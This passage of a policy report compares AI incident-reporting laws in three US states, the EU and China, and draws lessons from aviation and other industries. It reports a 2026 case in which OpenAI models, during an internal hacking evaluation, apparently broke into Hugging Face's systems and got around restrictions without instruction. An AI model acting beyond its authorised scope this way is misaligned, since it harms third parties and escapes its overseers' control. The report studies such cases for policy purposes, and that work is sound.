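| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred |
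| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First summary for lawmakers | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule covers only critical safety incidents, so a user who seems to be planning a shooting would not normally trigger it. Companies still decide for themselves whether to alert the police in such cases.

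A report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms must also include a question about whether the company was using the model internally. Developers may add details later but don't have to.

The fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though smaller frontier developers must report too. For a company just above that threshold, California's maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill allowed fines of up to $10 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), a hearing analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

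A federal law could override all three state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, describes New York's separate standard as in tension with the administration's push for a single federal law. In the view of another law firm, Crowell & Moring, the three states had essentially created a national framework without federal action by July 2026 (*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, the federal government was still grappling with the question in November. All three state laws let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead,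 if one is adopted and the state approves it.

### The EU and China

The EU's AI Act covers more models and less severe harm. It requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. An incident is serious if it leads to one death, serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

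Companies can sign the Act's Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code sets the deadlines for reporting a serious incident, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
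| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The first report describes the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that haven't signed the Code must still report incidents under the Act.

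Article 73 of the Act sets a separate reporting duty for AI systems in uses that the Act classes as high-risk. Those reports go to national regulators.

China's reporting duty is the broadest. Under a 2023 regulation on generative AI, companies that serve the public must give users a way to complain and must report illegal content to the government, as Wei and Heim note. If a company finds someone using its service for illegal activity, it must also restrict or suspend that user where appropriate, keep records and report the matter. The regulation sets no minimum level of harm for reporting, and it doesn't specify the number of days a company has to report or what a report must contain. Penalties come mainly from other laws, and officials can order a company to correct a problem or suspend its service.

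Separate Chinese rules, in force since November 2025, require most network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour.

Illegal content in China includes political speech that the government forbids. A Chinese company may therefore report government critics as well as fraudsters, so the broad duty to report is partly a tool of censorship.

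### Applying the laws to deliberate misuse

The next table applies these rules to five invented cases. The answers follow the most natural reading of the texts, though courts may read them differently. The last column assumes that the company offers its service to the public in China and has discovered the misuse.

| Case | The three states | EU Code | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scammers use a chatbot to steal $40 million | No | Probably, within 15 days, as serious harm to property | Yes |
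| A criminal directs an AI agent step by step through a hack that does $2 billion in damage | Probably not | Yes, within 5 days | Yes |
| A model gives a poisoner expert help with a nerve agent that kills 60 people | Yes, unless the same information was publicly available | Yes, within 10 days | Yes |
| Police arrest the poisoner before anyone is hurt | No | Probably not | Yes |
| A researcher finds a universal jailbreak that nobody has misused | No | Probably not | Probably not |

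As the second case shows, the state laws oddly count a cyberattack towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack may therefore be unreportable, however much damage it does, if a criminal supervises the model closely. In some of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's September 2026 report, people directed the model this closely.

None of the laws has a category for new kinds of misuse. A warning about a new kind of fraud would help most at the start, when there are usually few victims. In the American states, such fraud would probably never become reportable, because ordinary fraud under human direction isn't on the list of dangerous behaviours.

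### The Hugging Face breach

The first prominent test of SB 53 involved an accident rather than misuse. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had done this during an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities, apparently without anyone telling them to.

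*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the breach. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a sort that didn't occur. The fourth, deception by a model, applies only if several conditions are all met.

The first condition is that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The models got around its restrictions, but the public accounts don't show whether they tried to hide this. They may simply have used every means available to complete their task. The next condition excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to produce. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition, because OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill on set tasks and, as far as they know, hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.

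The hardest condition to meet is that the event showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the models had just carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is one of the behaviours the law lists. Arnold and Llerena reply that most improvements in AI make models more capable of harm, so greater ability alone may not be enough to meet the condition.

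Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't cover the breach, and that the state senator who wrote it, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. However, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, says it is unclear whether the breach met the threshold. Her office's answer fits the text of the law better, since the missing facts could settle the question either way.

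The missing facts show a flaw in the law's design. To know whether it must report an incident, a company first has to decide whether its model used deception and whether this increased a catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reports are supposed to help governments answer such questions.

The EU Code fits the breach better, because its five-day category covers cyberattacks and has no condition about deception. It is less clear how far the EU's duties extend to models used only internally, and at least one of OpenAI's models was unreleased.

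### Reports filed so far

California has a secure website where developers and members of the public can report incidents in confidence (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Neither the state nor any developer appears to have announced that a report has been filed. Outsiders can't check, because the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. Lawmakers may receive them, but possibly without material that companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025).

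California's first official summary, which must combine and anonymise the incidents, is due on 1 January 2027. A state list of agency reports doesn't yet show one (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). There are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess the company from a description of a single incident, so the state may publish little more than a count. If that count is zero, lawmakers won't be able to tell whether there were no serious incidents, the threshold excluded them, or companies failed to report them.

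There is also no public sign that California has penalised anyone for failing to report an incident. The best-known accusation under SB 53 concerns a different duty. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### Lessons from nine industries

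Governments have decades of experience with incident reports in other fields. Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that a system's purpose affects most of its other features. Some systems are meant to help an industry learn from mistakes, and others to hold companies responsible for harm. Few do both well, because people are less willing to report their mistakes if they expect a fine, so an industry that wants both may need two systems.

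**Mandatory or voluntary.** Mandatory reports usually cover severe harm, such as aircraft collisions or deaths in hospitals. They can be a government's main source of information. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database came from manufacturers that were legally required to submit them. Voluntary systems collect reports of less serious events and reports from people who have no legal duty to report. The state AI laws provide for mandatory reporting but little voluntary reporting. Members of the public can use California's website, but only to report the same narrow set of critical safety incidents.

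**Near misses.** In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. Near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events, according to another estimate. If AI incidents followed a similar pattern, laws that require reports only after death or injury would leave out most of the available evidence. The pattern may not carry over to misuse, though, because an AI company may not notice a failed attack, whereas a nurse who nearly gives the wrong drug usually knows it.

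Near misses in AI misuse could include a foiled plot or a jailbreak that testers find before criminals do. Wei and Heim report a consensus that people who disclose their own near misses shouldn't be punished, since nobody was harmed.

Employees who fear losing their jobs may need to report anonymously. Companies that are legally required to report usually give their names, though the government may keep those names confidential.

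Companies could report incidents to a regulator or to a neutral body. A regulator can act on what it learns, such as by ordering a company to fix a fault. But companies may tell it as little as possible, and it may not want reports that make its own work look bad. Companies may trust a neutral body more because it can't punish anyone. California's arrangement falls between the two. Reports go to an emergency agency, but that agency may pass them to other parts of government, and the attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own safety policy. None of the three states promises that a report won't be used to help prove such a case.

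To learn from incidents, someone has to investigate each report, compare it with others, and check whether the resulting changes work. Wei and Heim think AI lacks agreed methods for most of this. Overlapping reporting requirements can make this work harder. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. An AI developer could soon have to report the same incident to three states and the EU, with deadlines from two to 15 days.

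### What aviation does differently

American aviation uses separate systems for accidents and smaller mistakes. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The National Transportation Safety Board, which has no power to regulate, investigates accidents with help from outside experts and the companies involved. Pilots and others can voluntarily report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since the 1970s.

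Pilots have little reason to tell a regulator about a mistake they corrected before anyone was in danger, such as misreading an instruction and descending too low, because the regulator might suspend their licence. They can instead report it to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details from each report, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use the report to punish the pilot. If several pilots describe the same confusion, NASA can warn the industry before it leads to a crash. NASA has received more than two million reports, some containing information that wasn't available from any other source.

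An equivalent for AI might let an engineer report that a model had given a fraud gang useful help for a week before anyone noticed. The neutral body would remove the company's name, look for similar reports from other developers and send out a warning. But removing the name would protect the engineer less than it protects a pilot. There are many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, and the prompts and model details that other companies need could reveal which developer was involved.

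A neutral operator doesn't guarantee success either. NASA also runs a confidential system for railways, inspired by the aviation one, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some of those later left because they thought it didn't work. The FAA involved the aviation industry in designing its system from the start, and it runs other voluntary programmes with labour unions.

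Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as readily as airlines. AI developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical information, and have almost no unions. AI also causes harm in many industries at once, so more people would have to take part. A regulator that built a close relationship with the developers might also start to serve their interests instead of the public's.

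### How low the threshold should be

Critics of the current laws want governments to learn about dangers before people die. Arnold and Llerena point out that even without a reporting law, a government would hear about an event that killed 50 people. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced ability in fields such as biology or hacking, or reveal a failure of safety or security. They argue that companies could file many more reports with little effort, because the reports states now require are so short.

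California's high threshold was partly the result of political bargaining. According to the committee analysis, it was among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns, and they also narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

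In December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also require companies to report incidents in which they lose control of a model. The legislature can take it up in January. If the bill leaves the rest of the definition unchanged, most fraud, propaganda and surveillance would still go unreported, because the list of dangerous behaviours doesn't include them when a person is in charge.

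The Frontier Model Forum warns that regulators could overlook serious cases if the threshold for reporting is low. Suppose that ten events a year reveal a new danger and 3,000 others are routine. If each report takes two hours to read, reading them all would take about 6,000 hours a year, or three full-time analysts. A government can afford that. The main problem is recognising the ten reports that matter, which is difficult when each contains only a date and a short statement.

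A stronger argument against low thresholds is that companies may write down less, or look less carefully, if every discovery creates a legal duty. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms sometimes keep fewer records when they fear the records will be used in court. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger if the duty depends on a company's own risk assessments, because a company could avoid reporting by doing fewer or weaker ones. They would set minimum standards for the assessments and let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Legal protection might also help. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

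Vague thresholds cause trouble whether they are high or low. When the American car-safety regulator failed to specify which documents about defects it wanted, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the problems the regulator had identified. The word "deceptive" in the state AI laws is similarly open to dispute.

Both sides could accept a two-stage reporting duty. A company would send a brief notice about a fairly broad range of events, then a full account only of those that are severe or that officials ask about. The EU Code already separates the first report from the final one, though only for serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies report less urgent events periodically, so that engineers can repair the damage first.

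### Does reporting speed up repairs?

There seems to be no direct evidence that a legal duty to report shortens the time to fix an AI misuse, because the laws are too new and California's reports are secret. The closest evidence comes from data breaches. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that consumer complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report thefts even when the thieves also took the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

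These results suggest that mandatory reporting can reduce harm, but not that it makes repairs faster. Companies may have improved their security to avoid an embarrassing report, which would prevent breaches instead of shortening them. The effect could also be weaker for AI misuse, because a company can encrypt its customers' data but can't list every harmful use of a general-purpose model.

The state laws give little reason to expect that a company that reports an incident will fix the problem much faster. Their reporting deadlines start only after the company discovers the incident, so they don't directly shorten the time to detect it, and the laws set no deadline for a fix. A report could help other developers find the same misuse sooner, but the laws name only government bodies as recipients. Arnold and Llerena want officials to have the power to warn vulnerable companies and the public.

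Better reports could at least show whether repairs are getting faster. Arnold and Llerena list unanswered questions about the Hugging Face breach, including how long OpenAI took to detect it and then to contain it. States could use their reporting forms to ask for the dates of the first misuse, its detection, the decision and the working fix. New York's office could require these dates without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets it demand further information after an incident.
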